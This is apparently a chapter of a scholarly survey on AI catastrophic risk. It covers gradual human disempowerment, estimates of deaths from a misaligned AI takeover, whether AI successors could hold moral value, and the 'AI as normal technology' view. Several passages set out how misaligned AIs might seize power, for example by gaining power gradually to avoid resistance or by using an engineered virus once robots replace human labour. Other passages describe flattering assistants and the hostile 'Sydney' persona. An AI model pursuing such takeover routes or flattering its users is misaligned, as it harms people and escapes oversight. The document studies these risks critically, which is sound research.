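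A small early example is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. Kulveit and colleagues report that a few lines of prompting could bring out similar behaviour in models from other companies. The episode did little harm, but it shows a cultural pattern spreading partly because machines reproduce it easily.

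Competition would drive the change. A firm whose managers check every decision loses business to a faster one that lets AI decide. Employers must pay minimum wages and social contributions for people but not for AI. Students and firms stop investing in skills that they expect machines to take over, and the resulting shortage of skilled people makes automation even more attractive.

### How loss in one system speeds up the others

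Governments can regulate companies and public opinion can restrain governments, so these systems may correct one another. Kulveit and colleagues reply that companies can also influence governments and the public. The tobacco industry used its profits for decades to shape both policy and attitudes to smoking, and companies that profit from replacing people could use theirs in the same way.

Attempts to fix one system can also overload another. If the state supports people who have lost their wages, they come to depend on it. If it also protects them from AI propaganda by controlling what AI may publish, it gains power over what voters believe. Giving voters more direct control over the state would limit that power but leave the state more exposed to whatever was manipulating the voters.

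An invented model shows how much this could matter. Suppose people begin with 100 points of influence in each of the three systems, and automation removes 2 points from each every year. If the systems don't affect one another, people lose 20 points in ten years, and the last point goes after fifty. Now suppose that every point already lost in one system costs each of the other two an extra 0.05 points a year. If L is the number of points lost so far in each system, then

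yearly loss = 2 + 0.1 × L

After ten years people have lost about 32 points instead of 20, and they lose what remains by the end of the nineteenth year. The early years look almost the same in both cases, so observers might not be able to tell which case they were in.

Later papers try to identify where the spiral would start. *Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that it starts with culture, because culture shapes the values people use to govern the economy and the state. It claims that recommendation algorithms have already shifted elections and radicalised politics, but the source it cites dates from 2014, which is thin support for so strong a claim. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) starts with work instead, arguing that people will compete with colleagues who use AI assistants before they compete with independent AI agents. If these teams of people and AI assistants win business while their output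 drifts away from human values, human influence could decline even while people keep their jobs.

### Weakening a society until a shock breaks it

Kasirzadeh's version draws on systems analysis, which studies how the parts of a complex system affect one another. She describes how a disturbance begins in one place, spreads along connections, grows as failures reinforce one another, and pushes the whole system across a threshold into a different state. She focuses on economic, political and military systems. A single superintelligence could disrupt all three. In the accumulative case, many ordinary AI systems each disturb one cluster of institutions, and the disturbances combine.

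Slow damage can end in sudden collapse when a system crosses a threshold. Suppose five power lines each carry 75 units and can carry at most 100. If one fails, the other four carry about 94 each, and the lights stay on. Over the next few years, demand rises until each line carries 85. Nothing seems wrong, but the same failure would now leave the other four carrying about 106 each, and they would fail too.

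Her main scenario, the "perfect storm MISTER", is set in 2040. MISTER stands for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and the erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. AI-generated falsehoods have made public debate nearly impossible. Criminals turn household devices into networks that attack infrastructure, and small laboratories can use AI to design pathogens. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and a basic income has fallen short because companies resisted the taxes needed to fund it. The world economy has split into American and Chinese blocs with separate technologies and financial systems.

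An AI-driven cyberattack then hits power grids on three continents. Markets crash, and people riot. Years of disinformation have left them unwilling to trust official instructions, and governments are too busy at home to help one another. Minor faults in the AI systems that run hospitals and communications become serious under the strain. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

Each link in this chain is believable, but the scenario gives little reason to think that the survivors could never rebuild. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity, and replies that the modern world is much more tightly connected, as the rapid spread of COVID-19 showed. That suggests a collapse could reach every country, but tight connections alone wouldn't make it permanent, and the world economy recovered from COVID-19. Her hypothesis predicts total loss by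 definition, but the scenario itself only makes plausible a terrible global disaster of uncertain length, in which a great many people now living would die.

She doesn't try to say where the threshold lies either. She suggests that historical precedents, expert judgement and continuous monitoring could help locate it, and wants computer simulations to test the hypothesis. Until somebody runs them, the model describes how a collapse could happen but not how likely it is.

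Some later work puts Kasirzadeh's hypothesis and Kulveit's under one heading. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) defines "gradual loss of control" in nearly her words, then traces a path on which AI takes people's jobs until they can't afford to live. Grouping the two hypotheses blurs an important difference. A society on the way to Kasirzadeh's collapse shows more and more damage, while one on Kulveit's path could have falling crime, rising output and excellent public services until very late.

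### A state that stops living on wages

Taxation is a clear example of how a working institution could stop answering to people. A hypothetical country has an economy of 100 units, of which 60 go to workers as wages and 40 to owners as profits. The government taxes wages at 30% and profits at 15%. It collects 18 units from workers and 6 from owners, so three quarters of its revenue comes from people's work.

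AI then doubles the economy to 200 units, while wages fall to 20. At the same tax rates, the government collects 6 units from workers and 27 from owners. Its total revenue has risen from 24 to 33, so it can easily afford an income for everyone who has lost a job. But workers now provide only 18% of the revenue, so a general strike that would once have bankrupted the state would now be a nuisance. The table shows the rest of this change through to its end, using mechanisms that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

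| Stage | What people lose | What could still reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Firms replace workers with AI | Most of their wages | Strikes, elections, new laws on tax and ownership |
| The state lives on AI profits and pays citizens an income | The threat to withhold work or taxes | Elections, courts, mass protest |
| The state automates its offices, police and army | Officials and soldiers who could refuse an order | Elections, if the winners can command the machines |
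| AI drafts, interprets and enforces the law | The ability to understand and challenge decisions | Leaders who still know how to change the systems |
| The systems work around their nominal leaders | Any decision that counts | Nothing that people can do |

Most citizens pass the point of no return at the third stage. Before then, a government that cancelled elections would need thousands of people to enforce the decision, and some of them would refuse. After that, citizens have influence only if whoever commands the machines allows it. But a small group may still hold enormous power at that stage, and humanity as a whole loses control only at the fifth. Christiano described the end of the process in a 2021 interview with AXRP, a podcast on AI safety. Once people have delegated their work to something like 100 billion AI employees, he said, they have no other way of getting it done, and the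 employees could stop them from trying.

The real-world evidence comes mainly from "rentier states", which live on income from oil or similar sources instead of taxing their citizens. They tend to be less accountable, and they can use the money to keep the army and the elite loyal. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) uses this comparison to argue that governments should pass taxes on AI before they lose the incentive to look after their people. It also claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia, where citizens are fairly well off but have little say in government. This makes Saudi Arabia a better illustration of disempowerment than a poor country.

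Oil doesn't always have this effect. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so it seems to matter which comes first. Retired people also show that a group can live largely on public money and keep a lot of political influence. But both Norway and retired people still depend on human officials, soldiers and workers, and nobody has observed a state that could function without any of them.

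### Whether people would notice and respond

The most detailed criticism of Kulveit's argument is *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a set of rough notes by the researcher Tom Davidson. He thinks the convincing versions of the argument either depend on misaligned AI or end with power concentrated among a few people. He can imagine everybody losing control even if developers solve alignment, but guesses that this is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

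One of his reasons is that aligned AI would warn people. The leaders of a few governments and AI companies could each ask a truthful superhuman AI adviser where events were heading, and they would learn that they were about to lose everything. Because there are few of them and they deal with one another repeatedly, they could probably agree to stop.

This objection is strong against any story in which leaders lose control because nobody understood the danger, but weaker if they understand the danger and carry on. A president who is told that an automated army is risky may still build one because a rival is doing so. It also matters whose interests the AI serves. A ministry's AI might be perfectly aligned with the ministry, whose interest in its own survival and growth can differ from the interests of the people who nominally run it.

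Davidson himself sketches a world in which the warnings fail. Hundreds of companies sell AI products, and customers prefer assistants that flatter them and play down distant dangers. Some people still buy truthful AI, but everyone else treats their warnings as an attack. People who refuse to use misaligned AI fall behind economically, while those who use it gradually come to believe that doing so is justified. Davidson found this scenario more convincing than he had expected. However, it requires AI that is misaligned enough to neglect human interests but not enough to seize power. He doubts this would last, because millions of AI systems would work on alignment for years and either largely solve it or turn out to be misaligned enough to seize power.

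Owning property might also protect people. Davidson argues that if AIs earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If AIs do earn wages, competition among easily copied AIs could push their pay down to the cost of running them, and governments could tax the rest. People with money would also remain the main customers for culture, so they could reward ideas that were good for them.

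Wealth doesn't always preserve power. Kulveit and colleagues cite Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, who began the industrial revolution in a very strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. Owners also depend on the state to enforce their property rights. A worker whose savings are confiscated can still earn wages, but someone who lives entirely on dividends would have no other income. Most people own little capital, and Davidson accepts that only a small fraction of humanity would own enough to matter. His argument is therefore a much better reason to expect that some humans would keep control than that most people would be protected.

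Votes could become nominal, like the British king's authority over public money. Britain's tax authority still collects revenue in his name, but he has no say in how the government spends it. British kings lost their power through open conflict, however. Charles I was executed after losing a civil war, and Parliament replaced James II. If AI systems also had to defeat people openly to take power, the result would look more like the takeovers in the previous section than a gradual loss of control.

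A slow process should also leave time to correct it. Davidson suggests postponing much of the work on gradual disempowerment, because people will understand the problem better as it develops and will have powerful AI to help them. By contrast, he argues, takeovers and coups may be too advanced to stop by the time anyone notices them. Postponing the work makes sense for the first two stages of the tax example, when new laws could still restore what people had lost, but it makes less sense for the third, because a state that has automated its army may not give its citizens another chance to object.

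### Resistance and the point of no return

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, raises a different objection to both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit, which is that in their accounts feedback loops only ever make things worse and the public mostly watches. Real societies fight over new technology. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly over AI. Jedlička adds that those now losing work to AI are often skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than the machine-breakers were. He also expects Europe, China and the United States to develop along different paths because their laws and institutions differ, whereas Kulveit and colleagues predict a loss that is "global and permanent".

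His examples show that people resist, but not that resistance works. The looms stayed, and he concedes that the direct impact of such revolts was often short-lived. Differences between countries are more promising, because a country that kept its people in control could show others how to do it. But Christiano expects such a country to fall behind its competitors, as does Kulveit's group. Much would then depend on the size of the economic penalty, which none of them estimates.

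Resistance can be added to the earlier model. Suppose people win back up to 0.3 points a year for every point they have lost, but can only push back in proportion to the influence they still have. Then

yearly loss = 2 + 0.1 × L − 0.3 × L × (1 − L/100)

Human influence now declines by about 12 points and then levels off. If a crisis suddenly takes the loss to 30 points, people recover. But above about 54 points, they no longer have enough influence to win back what they lose each year, and the decline continues until they have none left. Either the critics or the defenders of gradual disempowerment can be right about this imaginary society, depending on whether the loss is below or above 54 points. The numbers are arbitrary. If resistance is weaker, at 0.2 points instead of 0.3, no level of loss is safe, and people eventually lose all their influence.

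Conflict could also make a gradual process sudden. Jedlička uses "social singularity" to mean an abrupt break in society caused by the expectation of very advanced AI, possibly before that AI exists. If workers, companies and governments all believe that the winner will hold power permanently, they have reason to fight early. Someone persuaded by his criticism might therefore consider a peaceful, gradual loss of human influence less likely and a violent crisis more likely.

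### How much a slow loss would destroy

Christiano's slow decline ends in a partial loss of human control. He writes that by the time humanity's descendants or machines spread through the stars, present human values are "just one of many forces in the world", and not an especially strong one. If those values still determine how a few per cent of resources are used, the fraction of value retained might be a few per cent or much higher, depending on the moral view. After a correlated automation failure, people would have no control, and the fraction would depend on the surviving systems' goals, which Christiano doesn't specify.

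Kulveit and colleagues describe a range of outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people stay wealthy, perhaps wealthier than today, but own a shrinking share of an economy increasingly devoted to computations of no use to them. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs, because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy, or because nobody finds it profitable to maintain the supply chains that feed them. Kulveit and colleagues also consider human extinction plausible. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, says he thinks people are unlikely to survive for long after losing control.

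For people to starve in a vastly richer world, loss of control would have to be followed by AI systems keeping almost everything and nobody with any power caring enough to spend a tiny part of it on food. Providing 8 billion people with $10,000 a year each would cost $80 trillion, which is most of today's world output but only about 1% of an economy a hundred times as large. Land and energy might also become more expensive, so this calculation doesn't guarantee that people would have enough. Still, people alive today could fare well even if humans lost nearly all of their influence.

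Davidson questions whether giving up control would be a loss, because people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and aligned AI might make better decisions for them than they make for themselves. Kulveit and colleagues count the loss of influence as a catastrophe even if living standards never fall, because humanity could no longer direct resources to its chosen ends. But if the AI chose those same ends and pursued them well, people would lose only whatever value there is in deciding for themselves.

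## What would survive an AI takeover

An AI that shares no human goals might still leave people alive. Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI takeover to kill everyone. Some researchers who also fear a takeover expect many people to survive it, though they agree that most of the long-run future's value would probably be lost. A takeover's outcome should therefore be measured in two ways, because the share of people now living who survive could be close to 100% while the share of long-run value that is kept is close to zero.

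Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, guesses in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025) that if misaligned AIs take over, there is about a 25% chance of human extinction and the expected death toll is about half of all living people. He describes the piece as low-effort notes on a very speculative topic. Someone who accepts the 25% figure and gives such a takeover a 20% chance would put the chance of extinction by this route at about 5%.

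Greenblatt counts some outcomes as death that a doctor wouldn't, such as an AI altering people's minds without their informed consent until they are effectively someone else. He doesn't count uploading, in which an AI copies a person's brain into software, as death if the person would be content with it on reflection. Extinction means that the takeover causes every human to die within 300 years.

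### What it would cost to spare people

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares applies the argument about resources to an AI that has no concern for people. If it surrounded the Sun with machinery to collect the light, the Earth would freeze. The abundance of energy elsewhere in the universe wouldn't help, since the AI could take that energy and the Sun's too. Greenblatt agrees that complete indifference would be fatal. In that case, he expects people to die as a by-product of industrial growth that boils the oceans or takes the planet apart.

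Greenblatt disagrees with Soares about how little concern would be enough for an AI to keep people alive. The AI would mainly have to slow its industry down, causing a delay of probably less than a month and very likely less than a year. Because the universe is expanding, an AI that sets out later can reach slightly fewer distant galaxies. Greenblatt estimates the loss at well under a billionth of the resources that AIs would eventually control. In a rough calculation where the reachable resources shrink evenly to nothing over ten billion years, a year's delay would lose one part in 10 billion, and a month's delay one part in 120 billion.

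In a comment on Soares's post, Christiano gives a similar range, from one part in a billion to one part in a trillion. He points out that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and that people spend far more than that on many things they care about only slightly, including gods they are fairly sure don't exist.

An AI that cared very slightly about humans might keep them alive without giving them pleasant lives, so the survivors Greenblatt describes could include people who have lost everything else. He thinks that preserving the Earth's environment would take more resources than keeping people alive in shelters while industry destroyed the biosphere. Keeping them only as uploads might take even less, perhaps a trillionth of resources.

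### Whether AIs would pay

Greenblatt puts the chance that AIs have at least this small motivation at about 85%. They might care a little about people for their own sake, or they might expect someone else to reward them for keeping people alive. An AI might expect to meet aliens who would give it something in return for living humans. It might also engage in "acausal trade", a kind of bargain between parties who can't communicate but can each predict what the other would do. For example, an AI might spare people because it predicts that a distant civilisation would reward AIs that spare their makers.

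A later comment by Greenblatt suggests that much of the 85% depends on trade. He gives a 35% chance that AIs care enough for their own sake, and a 75% chance that trade would give them enough reason, provided that they care about acausal trade and nobody offers more for a different outcome. If the two were independent and the conditions were met, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.65 × 0.25, or about 84%. The figure must be lower because the conditions might fail and he accepts that the two are correlated. A reader who dismisses trade with unseen aliens as too fanciful would be left with 35%.

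A small motivation might also fail to save people, which Greenblatt considers about 20% likely. The AI might be impatient. If it valued everything 1% less for each year of delay, waiting a month would lose it about 0.08% of what it wanted, hundreds of thousands of times more than a billionth. An AI that impatient would also have less reason to seize power over the distant future, and more reason to accept a deal from people now. The AI might also never get around to such a minor task, just as large organisations seldom get around to theirs.

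AIs might also be racing one another. Suppose two equally large rivals each double their industry every month and will eventually divide the universe in proportion to their size. If one pauses for a month to protect people, it falls to half the size of the other, and its share drops from a half to a third. Together the two lose almost nothing, but the one that paused loses a third of what it would have had. Christiano considers conflict between powerful AIs the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. Having many AIs could protect people if the AIs restrained one another, but competition and conflict between them might make it worse for people than having a single ruler.

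### Adding up the deaths

Multiplying the 85% chance of a small motivation by the 80% chance that it is enough gives 68%. Greenblatt also sees a 30% chance that AIs have a much larger motivation, worth more than a thousandth of their resources. This lowers the chance that the motivation is not enough from 20% to about 15%, which raises the result to 72%. Some AIs might not want to expand quickly, which raises it slightly more. He concludes that there is a 25% chance that industrial growth kills a large share of humanity, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone.

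Greenblatt then adds deaths from other causes. AIs might want to harm people, perhaps because people appear so often in their training data that the AIs develop odd preferences about them, or because someone can extort others by threatening harm. He considers this unlikely. Deaths in the takeover itself are harder to predict, and he says they could range from almost nobody to most of humanity.

| Cause | Chance of extinction | Average share of people killed |
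|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | 30% |
| Hostile motives | 4% | about 7% |
| The takeover itself | 5% | 25% |

All of these figures are Greenblatt's except the 7%. It is based on his 8% chance that hostile motives lead to many deaths, which includes the 4% chance of extinction, and on the assumption that "many" means about 70% of people. His takeover figures apply to cases where industry doesn't kill everyone.

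If the causes are independent, the probability that humanity avoids extinction is 0.85 × 0.96 × 0.95, or 78%. That leaves about a 22% chance of extinction, which he rounds up to 25%. The average share of people who survive is 0.70 × 0.93 × 0.75, or 49% (about 4 billion of 8 billion people), so his estimate that about half would die also follows from his inputs. But this average combines a substantial chance that nobody survives with cases in which, by his estimate, about 65% of people do.

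The next table changes one input at a time. It assumes, as Greenblatt's figures suggest, that industrial expansion kills everyone whenever AIs have no motivation to spare people.

| Inputs | Chance of extinction | Average share of people killed |
|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt's inputs, unrounded | 22% | 51% |
| Hostile motives are twice as likely | 26% | 55% |
| The takeover is twice as deadly | 27% | 67% |
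| AIs are twice as likely to have no motivation to spare people (30%) | 36% | 60% |
| AIs have no motivation to spare people in 65% of cases | 68% | 80% |

The chance that AIs want to spare people has the greatest effect on the risk of extinction. The last row corresponds to the 35% chance that AIs care about people for people's own sake, leaving out trade as a reason to spare them. The average number of deaths depends just as much on how violent the takeover is, since a takeover could kill billions of people and still leave many alive.

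Greenblatt has revised his estimates more than once. In an earlier comment under Soares's post, he put the chance that AIs kill more than 99% of people at 50%, and the chance that they kill everyone in those cases at two-thirds, which makes extinction about 33% likely. He later cut the 50% to around 20%. After publishing his notes, he became more pessimistic again and raised the chance that industrial expansion kills most people from 25% to 35%, and the chance of something like extinction from 15% to 25%. If the new 25% refers to industrial expansion alone, the overall chance of extinction becomes about 32%. These changes are modest given how little evidence there is, but they came from further reflection rather than new observations, so the estimate is best read as one careful person's judgement.

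### Deaths during the takeover

Commenters on Greenblatt's notes mostly thought he had underestimated how violent the takeover would be. They argued that an AI only slightly more capable than humanity would be at risk of people launching missiles, sabotaging its machines or building a competitor. Once it had enough robots to do without human labour, it could remove all these dangers with an engineered virus. Greenblatt replied that human coups are often surprisingly bloodless, because killing people provokes resistance. The commenters objected that coup leaders want a population to rule and a world to trade with, and an AI with its own robots would need neither.

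Greenblatt's better answer is that an AI could gain power gradually. In *AI 2027*, a scenario he cites, killing many people early would only have provoked a stronger response, and by the end the AI was so powerful that killing people hardly affected its chances. He also asks how much an attacker gains from killing 90% of people instead of 30%. If attacking governments and armies were enough to prevent organised resistance, most civilians might survive the fighting.

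A sudden takeover by an overwhelmingly powerful AI could kill fewer people than a drawn-out struggle, provided that the AI had some wish to spare people once it was in control. An AI that leapt far ahead of everyone could take over without much bloodshed, since nobody could threaten it. Slower AI progress would produce weaker AIs that had to fight for power, and more failed takeover attempts, each of which could kill many people.

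### Why slight concern might buy nothing

Greenblatt's estimate assumes that an AI that cares slightly about people will spend a small share of its resources on them. One commenter calls this a fallacy. Someone who likes peaches much more than apples will buy only peaches, rather than fill 1% of their fruit bowl with apples. Likewise, an AI might prefer a universe with people to one without, other things being equal, but still prefer an extra galaxy to people.

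A small calculation shows how much depends on the form of the AI's goal. Suppose it can reach a billion galaxies, and sparing the Earth costs it one. If it values every galaxy equally, it will spare people only if they are worth more to it than an entire galaxy, which contains about a hundred billion stars. Now suppose that each further galaxy matters less to it, so that

value = ln(G) + c

Here G is the number of galaxies the AI keeps and c is the value it places on people's survival. If sparing people means giving up one galaxy in a billion, ln(G) falls by about 0.000000001, so the AI spares them if c is larger than that. Doubling its territory would raise ln(G) by about 0.69, so the AI would spare people even if it valued their survival several hundred million times less than doubling its territory.

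Greenblatt replies that he isn't relying on diminishing returns of this kind. He defines slight concern as a willingness to give up a billionth of one's resources, however much that billionth could buy. He says that even people who want to do as much good as possible probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain a galaxy, because they recognise that Earth is already inhabited. He accepts that an AI that cared only about the final arrangement of matter wouldn't be held back by this.

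The commenter and Greenblatt therefore agree on what each kind of AI would do but disagree about which kind training is likely to produce. Another commenter suggests that fixed shares are typical of people and committees but a poor model of an agent trained to maximise a score. Humans are the only available example of advanced intelligence, so it is hard to say whether respect for those already present is common among minds or a result of human evolution.

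### Soares's replies

Soares thinks that making an AI care even a tiny bit about people, in a way that lasts as it becomes more capable and reflects on its goals, is almost as hard as the whole alignment problem. A commenter on Greenblatt's notes agrees, arguing that if AIs reliably cared a little, developers could solve most of the problem by making them care more. Greenblatt answers that a small concern could appear by default, without serious effort from developers. He notes that humans give some weight to the preferences of others who already exist, even though that is a very specific thing for a mind to want. Developers might still not know how to strengthen a concern that appeared by default.

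Soares also uses environmental preservation to illustrate how a little concern could attach to the wrong thing. Humans who decide to preserve the environment might well redesign it to end the suffering of wild animals, or to suit their own taste. An AI that liked something about humanity might likewise replace people with an improved copy, which Soares doesn't count as leaving them alive. The objection is related to the fragility of value, but a tiny concern could keep billions of people alive even if it captured very little of what they value, as long as it was for the people who already exist.

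Soares accepts that an AI might store people's brain states and sell them to aliens. He doubts this is as likely as Greenblatt thinks, and he expects most versions to involve a stage that people would ordinarily call death. Someone might wake in an alien zoo after billions of years, or wake as several copies. There is also no reason to assume the highest bidder would want people to live freely. A commenter suggests that some aliens might pay more for unchanging specimens. Greenblatt thinks it would be surprising if the winning bidder wanted something people considered as bad as death, but no one can observe the bidders.

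Soares concedes, however, that he isn't arguing with high confidence that people would get no future at all. He mentions the possibility of a small one, on an asteroid turned into a computer or in an alien zoo. He hasn't thought much about which is more likely because he thinks it hardly matters compared with the loss of everything else.

### Billions of survivors and almost no future

A takeover that spared everyone could still destroy nearly all long-run value. Suppose AIs could reach a billion galaxies but left people only one, and the rest of the universe contained nothing worthwhile. If value is proportional to resources, one billionth of the potential value would remain. If people kept only the solar system, that fraction would be about a hundred billion times smaller, even if all 8 billion of them lived long and happy lives.

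Even if resources have diminishing returns, only a tiny fraction of the potential value might survive a takeover. For example, if value grows with the square root of resources, a billionth of the resources provides about 0.003% of the value. The fraction is large only if a single flourishing world already contains most of what matters. Someone with that view could consider it a fairly good outcome if a takeover left people on Earth rich and free.

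The gap between the two measures led to an argument in the comments on Soares's post. One commenter said that most people care much more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies. He argued that warnings of near-certain death, if exaggerated, could frighten people into supporting work whose real aim is the long-term future. Soares rejected the charge, saying that every outcome he considers likely involves something he would plainly call death. He also suspects that people who say they care mainly about themselves and those close to them would change their minds on reflection. Perhaps some would, but anyone warning people who have not changed their minds should still specify whether the danger is death or the loss of the long-term future.

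Greenblatt doubts that the number of deaths should change anyone's plans much, because a takeover would be terrible and people would lose control of the future whether 25% or 90% of them died. This reasoning holds for anyone who gives great weight to the long run. But for someone who cares only about people now living, the difference between 25% and 90% of 8 billion is 5.2 billion lives.

### Whether the AIs' own lives would count

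These calculations treat everything outside the human share as worthless. That may be wrong, because the AIs might have lives worth living. On Moorhouse and MacAskill's scale, extinction has a value of zero if there is no morally valuable successor. If humans died out and AIs filled the galaxies with flourishing minds, the fraction of value retained could be well above zero.

In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, the researcher Matthew Barnett argues that unaligned AIs will probably be conscious and share human social and moral concepts, and that from a cosmopolitan point of view they deserve life and liberty as much as people do. Elsewhere he argues that consciousness may not be rare if it arose independently in octopuses and humans, which are both widely thought to be conscious. Their last common ancestor was a very simple worm that lived more than 500 million years ago. Many theories also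 explain consciousness by the way a system processes information, and a machine might be able to do the same processing as a brain.

Barnett adds that an odd goal doesn't make a life worthless. Someone who longs for a luxury watch can get real satisfaction from buying it, and a conscious AI might get as much from making a paperclip. He also argues that humans in control wouldn't devote the universe to happiness, since most people spend their money on themselves and their families. He concludes that for a total utilitarian, who wants the greatest sum of wellbeing, it is unclear whether aligned AI would produce a better future than unaligned AI. He doesn't claim that a takeover would be harmless, and he values alignment for the sake of people alive today.

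Christiano distinguished whether an AI's experiences matter from whether it wants good things, two questions that this argument combines. Either could be true without the other. He thinks an AI's wants matter more in the long run because they determine what it builds. For example, a contented AI that wants only paperclips might fill the universe with them and be the only happy mind in it.

Critics of Barnett develop this point by comparing accidental wellbeing with wellbeing created on purpose. Suppose a computer doing ordinary work produces 1 unit of wellbeing as a side effect, while the same computer designed to support the best possible lives produces 1,000. A civilisation that uses all its computers for work averages 1 unit per computer, while one that devotes 1% of them to the best possible lives averages about 11 (0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 1,000). If a few people would use 1% of the computers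 this way, and no AI would, a takeover would lose about nine tenths of the value. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a takeover could lose most of the value even if most people are selfish.

Barnett asks why humans should be more likely than AIs to create good lives on purpose. AIs trained on human writing might care about consciousness too, and one that made itself blissfully happy for selfish reasons would still add to total happiness. One answer is that if humans stay in control, a moral view some people hold today is certain to have supporters, whereas AIs with their own values might not adopt it. Barnett replies that future generations might not adopt it either. Utilitarianism hardly existed 500 years ago and might be forgotten 500 years from now. His critics accept that human values change, but expect them to stay closer to present values than AIs' values would, because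 future people will have much more in common with present people than AIs do.

The takeover is also evidence about the AIs' values. People presumably tried to make them respect human lives and choices, and the AIs seized power anyway. An AI that disregarded existing people seems less likely to create good lives for others than one chosen at random from the AIs people might build. This counts against Barnett's conclusion in the case of a takeover, though the argument is weaker if the AIs rebelled because people were mistreating them.

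Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, argue that if people create AIs that merit moral consideration, it will be extremely hard to avoid both the danger of unaligned AI and that of mistreating AIs. A future under human control may therefore be worse than it looks, in which case a takeover would destroy less value. But AIs in power might also mistreat other AIs. If pain were an efficient way to direct workers, an AI indifferent to suffering could create vast numbers of workers that suffer, and the fraction of value retained could fall below zero.

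### Good successors

Christiano discussed whether an unaligned AI could be a worthy replacement for humanity in *When is unaligned AI morally valuable?* (2018). He rejected the intuition that people should be happy for their AI descendants whatever those descendants choose to do. He wrote that this intuition comes from thinking of AIs as children, but that one could just as well compare them to companies, and an automated PepsiCo that spread through the universe maximising its profits would be a poor replacement.

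Christiano described an unaligned AI that it might make sense to hand the world to. Developers would simulate evolution on Earth until it produced a civilisation slightly less advanced than their own. They would check whether its members would trust another civilisation in the same position, and if so would show them the real world and give them control. His reasoning resembles the golden rule. If many civilisations face extinction, each does better if they all hand over control to others that would have done the same. He considered the plan implausible as engineering and used it to show that an AI might be a good successor without being aligned with its makers.

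He still preferred aligned AI, because it would leave people free to hand over control later, after more thought. A takeover removes that choice. It also skips the tests his plan depends on, so his argument gives little reason to expect AIs that seize power to be good successors.

Forethought argues that deliberately handing control to AIs that pursue what is good could turn out better than a future that would otherwise fall far short of its potential. It suggests dividing space so that present human values govern the nearby region and distant regions produce as much value as possible. An AI that took power by force might make the same division if it happened to have good enough values, and then both measures could be high. The case for sparing people doesn't make this likely, because an AI can give up a billionth of its resources to spare them without using the rest for anything good.

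The next table compares the two measures under four assumptions about a takeover in a world of 8 billion people. The numbers are illustrations, not forecasts, and assume that value is proportional to resources.

| Assumption | People who survive | Retained fraction |
|---|---|---|
| AIs care about nothing of value | None | 0 |
| AIs give people a billionth of resources and use the rest for nothing of value | 8 billion | 0.000000001 |
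| AIs kill everyone, then use a tenth of resources for AI lives as good as any in the best future | None | 0.1 |
| AIs kill half of humanity while taking power, spare the rest, and run the universe on the labour of AIs that suffer | 4 billion | Below 0 |

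## The case that harms will be limited and recoverable

Every row of that table starts with AI systems taking power from people. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think people can stay in control without drastic laws or scientific breakthroughs. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed societies over decades. They also expect AI to cause serious harms, including accidents, misuse and greater inequality. They think these harms would be staggered, and institutions could respond to each as it came.

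A "normal" technology can still have severe or unpredictable effects. A follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), notes that the mental health problems some people developed after long conversations with chatbots surprised most observers, while the AI manipulation of elections that many had predicted hadn't happened. It concludes that institutions should get better at reacting to harms they can't foresee.

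### Slow adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor describe four stages between a laboratory result and a change in society. Researchers invent a method, companies build products with it, individuals learn to use the products, and organisations and laws eventually adapt. A more capable model mainly speeds up the first stage, and the later ones can remain slow. Air traffic control, for example, still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, even though the cost of the delay is well known.

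They also warn against confusing access with use. Almost a year after "thinking" models appeared in ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of its users chose one on any given day. In an American Medical Association survey, most doctors reported using AI, but that included transcribing dictated notes. About 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. These figures are from 2025 or earlier, and habits can change quickly. The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027*, argues in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that advanced AI would spread much faster.

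Slow adoption matters for safety because, on this theory, AI does most of its good and harm when people use it. In medicine, hospitals, insurers, regulators and courts can each restrict what an AI system does, whatever its developer intended. Narayanan and Kapoor think this would remain true even if AI learned to improve its own design, since many limits on its power are external. For example, a more intelligent system would still need a licence to prescribe drugs.

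They therefore reject the idea of a single critical moment, on which the case for sudden loss depends. In the index of their essays, they summarize *AGI is not a milestone* as claiming that no capability threshold will lead to sudden impacts.

### Attackers don't wait

A hospital may take ten years to reorganise its work around AI, but a criminal can use a new model on the day it comes out. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge this in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), and instead base their case about misuse on whether a new capability helps attackers more than defenders, and on how well society can withstand and repair the damage.

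The main precedent cited for this view is computer security. On the early internet, malicious programs called worms spread by themselves and caused billions of dollars of damage, and 15-year-olds brought down leading shopping sites and search engines. For a while attackers had a clear advantage. Software companies responded by paying people to report flaws, testing their products automatically and releasing fixes faster, while governments did not restrict access to computers. Some of the testing tools could find flaws on a scale no human could match, and anyone could download them, but defenders gained more because they had better access to their own systems.

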